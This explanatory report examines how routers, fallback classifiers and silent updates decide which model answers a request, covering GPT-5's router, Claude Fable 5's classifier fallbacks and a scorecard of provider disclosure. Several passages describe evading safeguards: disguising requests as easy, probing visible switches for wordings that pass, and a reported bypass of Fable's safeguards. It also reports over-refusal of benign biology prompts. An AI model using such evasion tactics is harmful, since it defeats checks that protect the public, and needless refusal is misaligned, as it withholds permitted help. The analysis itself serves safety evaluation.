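Using one model for everything also has a drawback. The least harmful of the 44 models refuses harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so a company that chose it from the harm results alone would probably annoy many of its users. A router trained only to avoid harm could favour the same model.

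### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Zhang and colleagues present routing as a clear improvement, while Bhatti and Vaddina find that it adds little. Much of the disagreement comes from the comparisons they chose. SCRouter's score measures progress from random choice towards perfect choice, and a single good model can also score well on that scale.

Bhatti and Vaddina's results show that a router can recover 61% of the gap between random choice and an oracle and be about as safe as one sensibly chosen model. For pools of three models, they report harm rates of 34.4% for random choice, 9.1% for an oracle and 19.0% for a router that always chose request by request. That router recovered (34.4 − 19.0) / (34.4 − 9.1), or 61% of the gap, which is almost exactly SCRouter's score. The best single model, picked with hindsight, had a harm rate of 16.6% and recovered 70%. The fairly chosen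 model in the table above, at 19.5%, would recover about 59%. The comparison with SCRouter is rough, because its score also covers usefulness and averages over costs.

The two routers also perform different tasks. SCRouter receives a mix of ordinary and security queries, and no single model was best at both, so it can gain a lot just by distinguishing the two kinds. Bhatti and Vaddina's router receives only harmful requests and has the harder task of predicting which model will fail on which request.

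The findings agree about unfamiliar requests. SCRouter's 60.9% comes from familiar sources, where Bhatti and Vaddina also find that routing helps. On new sources, its recovery for security fell by about 25 points. SCRouter might still beat a single model on new sources. Zhang and colleagues have the results of all 144 combinations, so they could check this by picking the best fixed combination from the training queries and scoring it on the new sources.

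Current evidence better supports using a router to separate dangerous-looking requests from ordinary ones than using it to choose a model for each dangerous request. Abbas and colleagues also recommend routing partly on how severe a failure would be. SCRouter doesn't do this. Its w measures how likely a request is to be a security query, not how much damage a bad answer could cause, so a request for an insult and a request for a bomb recipe could get the same w.

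### Choosing a model by speed

Some routers decide mainly by how quickly a model can answer. A phone can run a small model without waiting for a network, while a larger model in a data centre gives better answers but takes longer to reach. In *ConsRoute*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system with three levels:

| Where the model runs | Typical size (parameters) | Example |
|---|---|---|
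| On the device | under 4 billion | Qwen3-1.7B |
| On a nearby server | 7 to 30 billion | Qwen3-14B |
| In the cloud | over 30 billion | Qwen3-32B |

The router runs on the device and predicts how close in meaning the small model's answer would be to that of a larger cloud model. If the predicted similarity is high enough, the request stays on the device. This preserved more than 95% of the cloud model's quality while cutting delay and cost by nearly 40%.

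Qiao and colleagues suggest handling "simple or low-risk requests" on the device and complex or high-risk ones in the cloud. But they measure answer quality, delay and cost, so their results don't show whether risky requests go to the cloud. Their method could help with safety, because a refusal and a harmful answer have very different meanings. If the small model would comply where the large one would refuse, a well-trained router should detect the difference and send the request to the large one. To test this, researchers would have to include harmful requests in the router's training and evaluation. As the comparisons of derived models showed, a small model's refusals can differ greatly from those of a larger relative.

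A conversation can also stay with the model that started it. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) explains that the context builds up wherever the first requests go, so each routing decision affects the next. If a student begins with easy questions and the router sends them to the small model on the phone, that model may still be answering when the conversation turns to something dangerous. A test of single requests would not detect this, and neither SCRouter's benchmark nor most of HELM Safety covers longer conversations.

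Other routers respond to how busy the servers are. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists two that use signals such as queue lengths and recent delays. Such a router can send the same request to different models at different times of day. Suppose it ignores the content of requests and sends 10% of them to the cheap model at night but 70% in the afternoon, when the servers are busiest. With the two models from the earlier example, the harmful compliance rate is 3.8% at night and 14.6% in the afternoon. A tester who worked only at night would report about a quarter of the afternoon rate.

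Heavy load can weaken safeguards too. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its limits may shorten the context or switch off a component that verifies answers. Testing at realistic peak load would reveal both problems.

Published work on routing by speed has focused on quality, delay and cost, and nobody seems to have reported a harmful compliance rate for a device-to-cloud system. SafeRoute, the one safety router that *MultiTurnRoute* describes, chooses whether a small or a large guard model checks content for harm, but it doesn't choose which model writes the answer.

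### Adding a vision model to a text system

A system can also route requests by input type. Suppose the company with the study assistant has tested a text model and now wants to let students upload photos of textbook pages. The cheapest solution is to keep the text model and send any request with an image to a separate vision model. The old test results still apply to text requests, but not to requests with images.

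If the text model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the vision model with 10%, and a quarter of harmful requests include an image, the system complies with 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4% of harmful requests. That is twice the rate of the text model the company tested, even though that model hasn't changed.

An image can also change how a vision model treats the same words. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a blank image to harmless and harmful requests from OR-Bench. This clearly changed how readily the models refused in 17 of 22 settings. In 10 of those settings the models became stricter and refused more harmless requests, and in the other 7 they became more lenient and refused fewer harmful ones. Photographs shifted each model in the same direction as blank images did.

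*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reported large effects of images on refusal, even though it concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, a claim the blank-image study disputes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests in text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% in text alone and between 88% and 99% with any image. The text may well matter most on average while an image still changes the outcome for many requests. Testers also cannot assume that images make a model less safe, since GPT-4o had a much lower attack success rate with images than without them in the Appen ratings.

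These studies tested individual vision models, not systems that route between text and vision models. The main benchmarks for such systems focus on performance and cost. *VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares routers on 30,540 samples and 17 vision models, using tables of answer quality and cost. *MMR-Bench* (2026) measures how accurate routers are within a fixed computing budget. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), describes routing with images as underexplored compared with text, and Zhang and colleagues left it for future work. No one seems to have measured how often a routed text-and-vision system complies with harmful requests.

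*MMR-Bench* also reports that a routing strategy designed for text could outperform single vision models at the same cost. However, a router that reads only the text would miss a harmful image attached to a harmless question. The vision model might miss it too. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of requests that combined a harmful image with a harmless question.

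The company could test its new system by sending each harmful and harmless request as text alone, as text with an unrelated picture, and as a photo of the written request. Comparing the first two would show the combined effect of switching models and adding an image. To separate the two effects, the company could also send the text-only requests straight to the vision model.

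## Model switching in ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5

The routers in the last section choose a model mainly by price, speed or type of input. ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 also switch models based on a request's subject. In 2025, ChatGPT began sending emotional messages to a model that OpenAI considered better at handling them. Fable 5 sends risky technical requests to a model less capable of helping with them. In both products, a user who picked one model can get an answer from another, but only if a detector flags the request as sensitive.

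### The router that came with GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as several models under one name. According to OpenAI, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones, and a router chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over.

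OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often answers were correct. None of these three signals is a measure of harm. If users preferred the fast model's replies to some kind of risky request, the router could learn to send that model more of those requests.

That would matter because the two main models were not equally safe. These are the shares of jailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe reply from each:

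| Subject of the jailbreak | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |

An attacker could therefore gain something by making a request look easy, since easy requests went to the model that failed more often.

The usage limit could also change how honest the answers were. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, the reasoning model and its mini version behaved very differently:

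| SimpleQA, without web access | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46% | 55% | 22% |
| Invented answer | 47% | 40% | 26% |
| No answer (the remainder) | 7% | 5% | 52% |

The mini version gave far fewer correct answers than the full version, but also fewer false ones, because it declined about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the full version. A student who reached the limit while revising would therefore have started getting fewer answers, and a larger share of them would have been wrong.

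Many users disliked the router from the start. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they complained of losing control, and that some missed older models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

### Emotional messages sent to a stricter model

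On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second kind of switching. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said it would do this because reasoning models spend longer working through the context, follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. The jailbreak results above support the claim about adversarial prompts, but they are weak evidence of how well a model responds to someone in acute distress.

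By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system on a wider range of messages. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the system applied when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would switch temporarily, message by message, to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

People who had gone back to GPT-4o for its warmth were among the most likely to write emotional messages, so the switching probably affected them more than most users. The Decoder reported that one user's technical review found harmless emotional or personal prompts often going to a variant labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. A second variant, gpt-5-a-t-mini, appeared to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal. Critics found the switching patronising and said it made it hard to tell protecting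 children from restricting everybody. These findings came from users testing the product, so they show that harmless messages triggered the switch but not how often.

OpenAI did not notify users when ChatGPT switched models. According to Turley, ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. That is a poor check because the system routes each message separately, including the question. The technical review also found that prompts about the model's own persona or awareness triggered the switch, so asking about the model could conceivably change which one answered.

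A routing rule can go out of date even if the detector works perfectly, because an update can change which model is safest. On the mental health tests described earlier, OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5 Thinking (0.466) than for the August version of GPT-5 Instant (0.273), but a much higher one for the October version (0.944). The August figure comes from an earlier edition of the test, but the scores suggest that GPT-5 Thinking was the better choice in September and the worse one a few weeks later, after OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant. To keep sending people to the safest model, OpenAI would have to compare the candidates again after every update.

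In August, OpenAI planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future", which would remove the need to route between them. In November, GPT-5.1 still came in separate Instant and Thinking versions.

### Why Fable 5 hands requests to a less capable model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable is for everybody, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check Fable's conversations for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. If a classifier detected one of these in the Claude apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user.

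OpenAI chose its substitute for its better judgement. Anthropic chose one that could do less damage if it did comply. In the summary by Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. An invented example shows why this can work even if the substitute refuses less often:

| | More capable model | Less capable model |
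|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | 2% | 5% |
| Average damage per harmful answer | 100 | 10 |
| Average damage per harmful request | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Switching to the less capable model raises the harmful compliance rate from 2% to 5% but cuts the expected damage by three quarters. A tester who counted only harmful answers would conclude that the switch made the product less safe.

When the classifiers flag an app user's request and it falls back to Opus 4.8, the user still gets whatever help Opus is willing and able to give. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus answers them. Anthropic's launch post also includes a graph in which the classifiers stop Fable from making any progress on such tasks, but for that test Anthropic had set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them on.

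Anthropic presents fallback as "a far better experience than an outright refusal", but that depends on whether the substitute model answers. In RefusalBench, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign protein-design prompts and all of the dual-use ones. A biologist asking similar questions could have been switched from Fable to Opus and still been refused.

#### Who gets the fallbacks

Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says that in the other sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos.

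This average is of little use to the company with the biology study assistant. At launch, Fable fell back on most requests about biology and chemistry, so nearly every student's session could have triggered the classifiers. If the company had tested Fable on general questions, it would have learned almost nothing about the answers its students would get.

### The restriction that users could not see

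Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against requests to help build the most advanced language models. Anthropic worried that such help would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

This safeguard worked without notifying the user. According to the original system card passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal states or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

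The restriction would have affected few users, but critics objected to its secrecy. Willison called the hidden safeguard one of the "more eyebrow-raising details" in the system card. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* agreed that few users were affected, but took up their case from the standpoint of open-model development.

Anthropic backed down within two days, changing the system card on 11 June to say that this safeguard, like the others, triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, calls the hidden version a serious mistake, but he thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to restrict this use, and he is satisfied with a visible switch.

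Hiding a switch has a use, because someone trying to evade a classifier can learn from a visible switch which wordings fail and keep adjusting until one gets through. A developer may need to make a visible safeguard flag a wider range of requests to get the same protection, which means more false positives (harmless requests that trigger it).

But a hidden safeguard makes each false positive more harmful. A researcher whose legitimate work triggered it would have received worse answers under Fable's name, with no reason to suspect the safeguard. They might have blamed their own experiment or concluded that Fable was bad at the subject. Outside testers also could not have told a weakened reply from an ordinary one by the answer or the model's name. With a visible switch, the user can at least rephrase the request, try another model or report the mistake.

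### One model, several detectors

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first two months without announcing any change to the model itself:

| Date in 2026 | Change for users of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| 11 June | Visible fallback replaces the hidden safeguard |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access after US export controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
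| 7 August | Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier, with Opus 5 as the fallback |

The suspension followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If the fallback model would have given the same help, the attacker gained nothing by getting past the classifier.

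Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who tested Fable in early June could therefore have found Opus answering some of the same requests in July.

The August update, by contrast, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

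If a student had asked in June how a vaccine trains the immune system, the question would probably have gone to Opus 4.8. From August, Fable would probably have answered it. Questions about techniques in virology, toxicology or molecular design can still go to Opus 5, because Anthropic treats these subjects as dual-use. Beneficial and harmful uses can be hard to separate, since making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

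The 85% figure measures fallbacks, not how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate. Readers need both numbers to judge whether an update improved the classifier or only relaxed it, because a classifier that stopped working would also reduce fallbacks.

### Fallback in later Claude models

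When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The 85% figure may be a restatement of August's reduction. If it were a further 85% cut, only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks would remain.

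Axios also quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. False positives can therefore affect safety outside Anthropic's system, because a user who gives up on Fable may take both harmless and harmful requests to another provider with different safeguards.

Fable 5.2 keeps the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos instead. So two customers can send the same biology request to the same weights and be treated differently because only one has passed a verification programme.

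Classifiers that can decline a request are no longer limited to Fable. Anthropic's developer documentation also lists them for Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Software that calls these models gets a refusal with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and can opt in to a retry on another model. Several details affect which model a user ends up with:

- Anthropic recommends a fallback model for each category, and for some there is none. If a request asks the model to write out its internal reasoning, for example, the refusal stands.
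- Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that have fallback turned on usually go straight to the substitute for about an hour.
- If the substitute is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so the same request can get an answer on a quiet morning and a refusal on a busy afternoon.
- The setting does not carry over to calls that a tool makes to other models. An agent's main conversation can have a fallback while its helpers have none.

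A false positive has a longer effect when the substitute model stays in place after a switch. If a student's harmless question about toxins triggers Claude Fable 5's classifier, the substitute may also answer the next ten questions, including ones that Fable would have handled itself. ChatGPT's safety routing worked message by message, so a single mistake had a shorter effect, but one conversation could alternate between models with different styles.

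A single reply can also come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable while it is streaming an answer word by word, the substitute continues from the text already written. If the answer is not being streamed, the substitute starts again without the partial text. A tester using one mode might therefore get different replies than a customer using the other, even with the same two models and the same classifier.

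According to the developer documentation, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these included biology and the development of competing models but not cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity classifier probably still flags more harmless work than the others.

### What a detector's mistakes cost

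For either product, the average damage per harmful request depends on the detector as well as on the two models:

average damage = s × F + (1 − s) × M

Here s is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, M is the average damage when the main model handles a request, and F is the average damage when the fallback model does. With the invented values from earlier (M = 2.0 and F = 0.5), the average damage is 0.65 if the detector catches 90% of harmful requests and 1.25 if it catches half. Improving either model would not reduce the damage from requests that go to the other.

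The formula is optimistic for Fable because it treats the missed requests as typical. People who can disguise a request from a classifier are probably also better than average at getting the model behind it to comply, so the 10% of requests that the classifier misses could account for much more than 10% of the potential damage. Anthropic's tests against skilled attackers are therefore more informative than a catch rate on ordinary prompts. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours before launch, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

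ChatGPT's detector faces a different difficulty. People in distress are seldom trying to hide from it, but they may be a small share of all users. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency and distress appeared to be rare in its traffic. Suppose that 1% of a million messages show distress, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Messages | Switched to the stricter model |
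|---|---|---|
| Showing distress | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Not showing distress | 990,000 | 49,500 |

About 85% of the switched messages would come from people who were not in distress. Users' reports that ChatGPT kept switching on harmless messages could therefore be true even if OpenAI truthfully reported that it caught nine out of ten people who needed help. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would cut the wrong switches to 9,900, but if that required a stricter threshold, the detector would also miss more people in distress.

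Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off by setting its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls a *safety margin*. Clever wording may then get a request past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, because requests in the margin slip through first. At launch, Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

The two companies also risk different harms when a detector misses a message. In ChatGPT, the message stays with the model the user chose, which in September 2025 could be GPT-4o, whose sycophantic April update OpenAI had withdrawn. This mostly endangers the person who wrote the message. In Fable, the request goes to one of the most capable models available to the public, so a miss could endanger many other people.

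Testers can measure these errors more easily for Fable, because its API names the model that answered and marks where a switch happened. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AISI, can run Fable 5 with or without a fallback model. Testers could send the same harmful and harmless requests both ways to see how many the classifiers stop and how the fallback model handles those. In ChatGPT as Turley described it, a tester would have had to ask after every message which model was active, and could not have been sure that the answer applied to that message.

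## Whether a published safety result describes the model being served

In ChatGPT, a tester could not be sure which model had answered a message. Readers of system cards have a similar problem, because they usually have to take the developer's word that customers get the model it tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders can check. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without matching public disclosure. A provider can change a service at three layers:

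| Layer | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation or quantization | OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant under the same name |
| System | System prompts, classifiers, search, tools, routing, computing budgets | Anthropic's narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 |
| Surface | Differences between chatbot and API, or a change of model during a session | ChatGPT's switches to a stricter model without notifying the user |

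The companies announced the changes in the first two examples, but these changes still show why a model's name and weights are not enough to identify what a user gets. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules mostly concern the model layer, while many changes happen in the other two layers.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can stay on a specific version and whether the changelog mentions changes to refusals. They also scored seven hosts, which use their own servers to run models for customers, on four further questions.

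One person scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, date and exact passage used for each score. If no company seemed to have a property, the researchers searched current and archived pages for a counterexample. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

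| What the company provides | Companies (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documented names that a customer can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
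| A way for outsiders to match a response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it | 0 |

A customer who doesn't pin a version can end up using a different model from the one they tested. DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. A company could have used the name throughout without changing its code, even though it had run its original refusal tests on a model that DeepSeek had long since replaced. It could have learned of the new releases, but only by reading the notes.

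The scorecard measures only what providers disclose. It does not show how often they change their services without announcing it, and a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

### From a safety report to a reply

A company that pins a version may still not know whether a published result describes that version. The company with the study assistant pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI does not state in the card which dated snapshot produced those results. The company's own tests are therefore better evidence about its product than the card is.

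Anthropic comes closest to showing that its published results describe the model it serves. It says it ran the evaluations in the Opus 4.7 system card on the final released snapshot, and the model's API name always refers to the same snapshot. However, some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, but the scores don't necessarily describe the released version.

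A customer would still have to confirm that a reply came from the tested snapshot. The API returns a model name, but the provider supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers served under it match the tested ones.

The zero in the last row of the table depends on this strict standard. Under the written scoring rule, an outsider only has to be able to connect the model in the API to a published evaluation using public information. A customer who trusts the model name can arguably do that for Opus 4.7, so another rater might have given Anthropic the point. The zero is best read to mean that no provider offers proof of this connection, though customers may still get some information about it.

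Abraham and Bucknall could not measure routing because no API in their sample disclosed which route a request had taken. Anthropic's fallback responses do name the model that produced them, but customers have to trust that the name is correct.

The host can also affect how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not.

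Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from the deployment's contents. Any change to the contents produces a different hash, so a tester can record the hash and later request the same version. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but the example supports Abraham and Bucknall's argument that providers could link tests to deployed versions much more closely if they chose to. Developers of closed models could publish hashes too, because a hash does not reveal a model's weights.

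Outsiders can also test the service, but six of the nine companies have terms that could restrict this. Cohere bans benchmarking explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products, which a company might apply to an unwelcome test. These clauses don't stop all research, since many of the studies described so far tested GPT and Claude models. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith testing in the public interest.

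### Three triggers for disclosure or new tests

Rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
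| Drift | Replies to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing or the available tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger fills the largest gap, because it covers changes that don't alter the weights, such as a hidden fallback. It also lets a provider make a change before disclosing it. However, it requires the same notice for a corrected typo in a system prompt as for a new safety classifier, so readers could miss important notices among trivial ones.

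The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been a hard case for this system. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, so the capability trigger might not have fired. The drift trigger would have fired only if its prompts resembled the personal conversations in which the model flattered people. Even then, OpenAI would have had to update only its documentation.

Abraham and Bucknall offer the system as a starting point and leave its thresholds open to negotiation. They warn that providers could tune their models to a fixed set of prompts while behaviour on other prompts gets worse. Changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. They also expect providers to resist precise thresholds, because these would raise compliance costs, increase exposure to audits and leave less freedom to make unannounced changes.

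### Keeping the old version until the new one passes

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, propose one for developers:

1. Divide the requests into slices, such as subjects or languages, and set a tolerance for each slice, the largest drop in score that is acceptable.
2. Choose one candidate version using development data.
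3. Send the same fresh requests to the old version and the candidate.
4. Release the candidate only if the results show, for every slice, that any drop is within the tolerance. Otherwise, keep the old version.

The fourth step is stricter than checking that no slice got significantly worse. Suppose one slice consists of harmful biology requests, the score is the share refused, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The new version's true refusal rate is 20 points lower, but a small test, with a standard error of 10 points, happens to show a drop of only 10.

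At the usual 5% error level, the margin is 1.645 × 10, or about 16 points. The best plausible change is therefore −10 + 16 = +6 points, and the worst is −10 − 16 = −26 points. Two release rules treat this result differently:

| Rule | Releases the new version if | Decision here | Chance of releasing this version over many such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | the *best* plausible change is no worse than −5 | Release | 56% |
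| Certification | the *worst* plausible change is no worse than −5 | Keep the old version | 0.08% |

Under the first rule, a developer can make a bad version easier to release by testing it less. A finding of "no significant regression" in a new model is therefore reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect one.

The opposite mistake is more common. With a standard error of 10 points, certification would reject a version exactly as good as the old one about 87% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would cut that to about 20%. Getting to 2 points takes about 250 requests in the slice if the two versions treat 10% of requests differently, with as many changes for the better as for the worse.

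The rule does not need a stricter error level when there are many slices. A harmful version has at least one bad slice, where its chance of passing is at most 5%, so its chance of passing every slice is also at most 5%. But a good version has to pass every slice too, so adding slices makes it more likely to fail by chance.

### How far the experiments go

Most of the paper's experiments are simulations. One compared the release rules on 32 slices with 512 examples each, where one slice had dropped by 2.2 points and the tolerance was 2. The rule that allows release unless harm is detected approved the new version in 99.7% of trials, and certification approved it in 2.6%. The first rate is so high because the drop was barely over the limit, so a test for harm could hardly have detected it. When every slice was safe, certification approved the new version in only 24% of trials, but with 2,048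 examples per slice it did so almost every time.

Another simulation tested 100 harmful candidates. When the developer could release any candidate that passed an ordinary test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer who keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same requests runs a similar risk, so Zhang, Wu and Qian require new data after a failure.

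A third simulation blended the weights of the old and new versions. Blending two parts of the model in different proportions preserved almost four times as much improvement as using one proportion throughout, but the researchers had designed the example so that separate proportions would help.

Only the experiments on recognising handwritten digits used trained networks, and those networks were small. In all ten runs, the rule rejected the candidate and kept the old network. In five runs, the candidates were blends with a network that had been trained further on all ten digits. These candidates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old network.

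The rule had almost no chance of approving anything, because each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. To pass with a tolerance of 3 points, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the old network on every digit, which is impossible if the old network is already right more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the fallback works, but not that the rule can approve a good upgrade.

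Zhang, Wu and Qian calculate that reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 examples per slice. Their formula holds however often the two versions differ. If the versions differ on 10% of requests, a standard approximation gives about 300 examples, but without the same strict guarantee.

The paper proposes the procedure for large language models but reports no results from trying it on them. An appendix describes how researchers could test it on at least two public model upgrades.

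In practice, the procedure would protect only the slices that somebody thought to define. Small losses can also add up unless the developer also compares each version with a fixed reference. Five upgrades that each lowered a slice's score by 3 points would leave it 15 points worse. Customers can't always keep the old version, either. The company with the study assistant will lose access to gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December, whether or not the replacement passes its tests.

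### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

EU rules let developers rely on some earlier results. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation, so it is of little help to a customer who wants to know whether a new version refuses more harmless questions.

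Developers who sign the Code carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they need not repeat parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". They must update the assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". This could happen if further post-training or new tools materially change the model's abilities or tendencies. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must finish updating the assessment before releasing the change.

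A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. By the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on light-weight capability benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
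- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment with acceptable results. A model that was already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

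If a model qualifies, the developer can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk and does not have to give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify its decision to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

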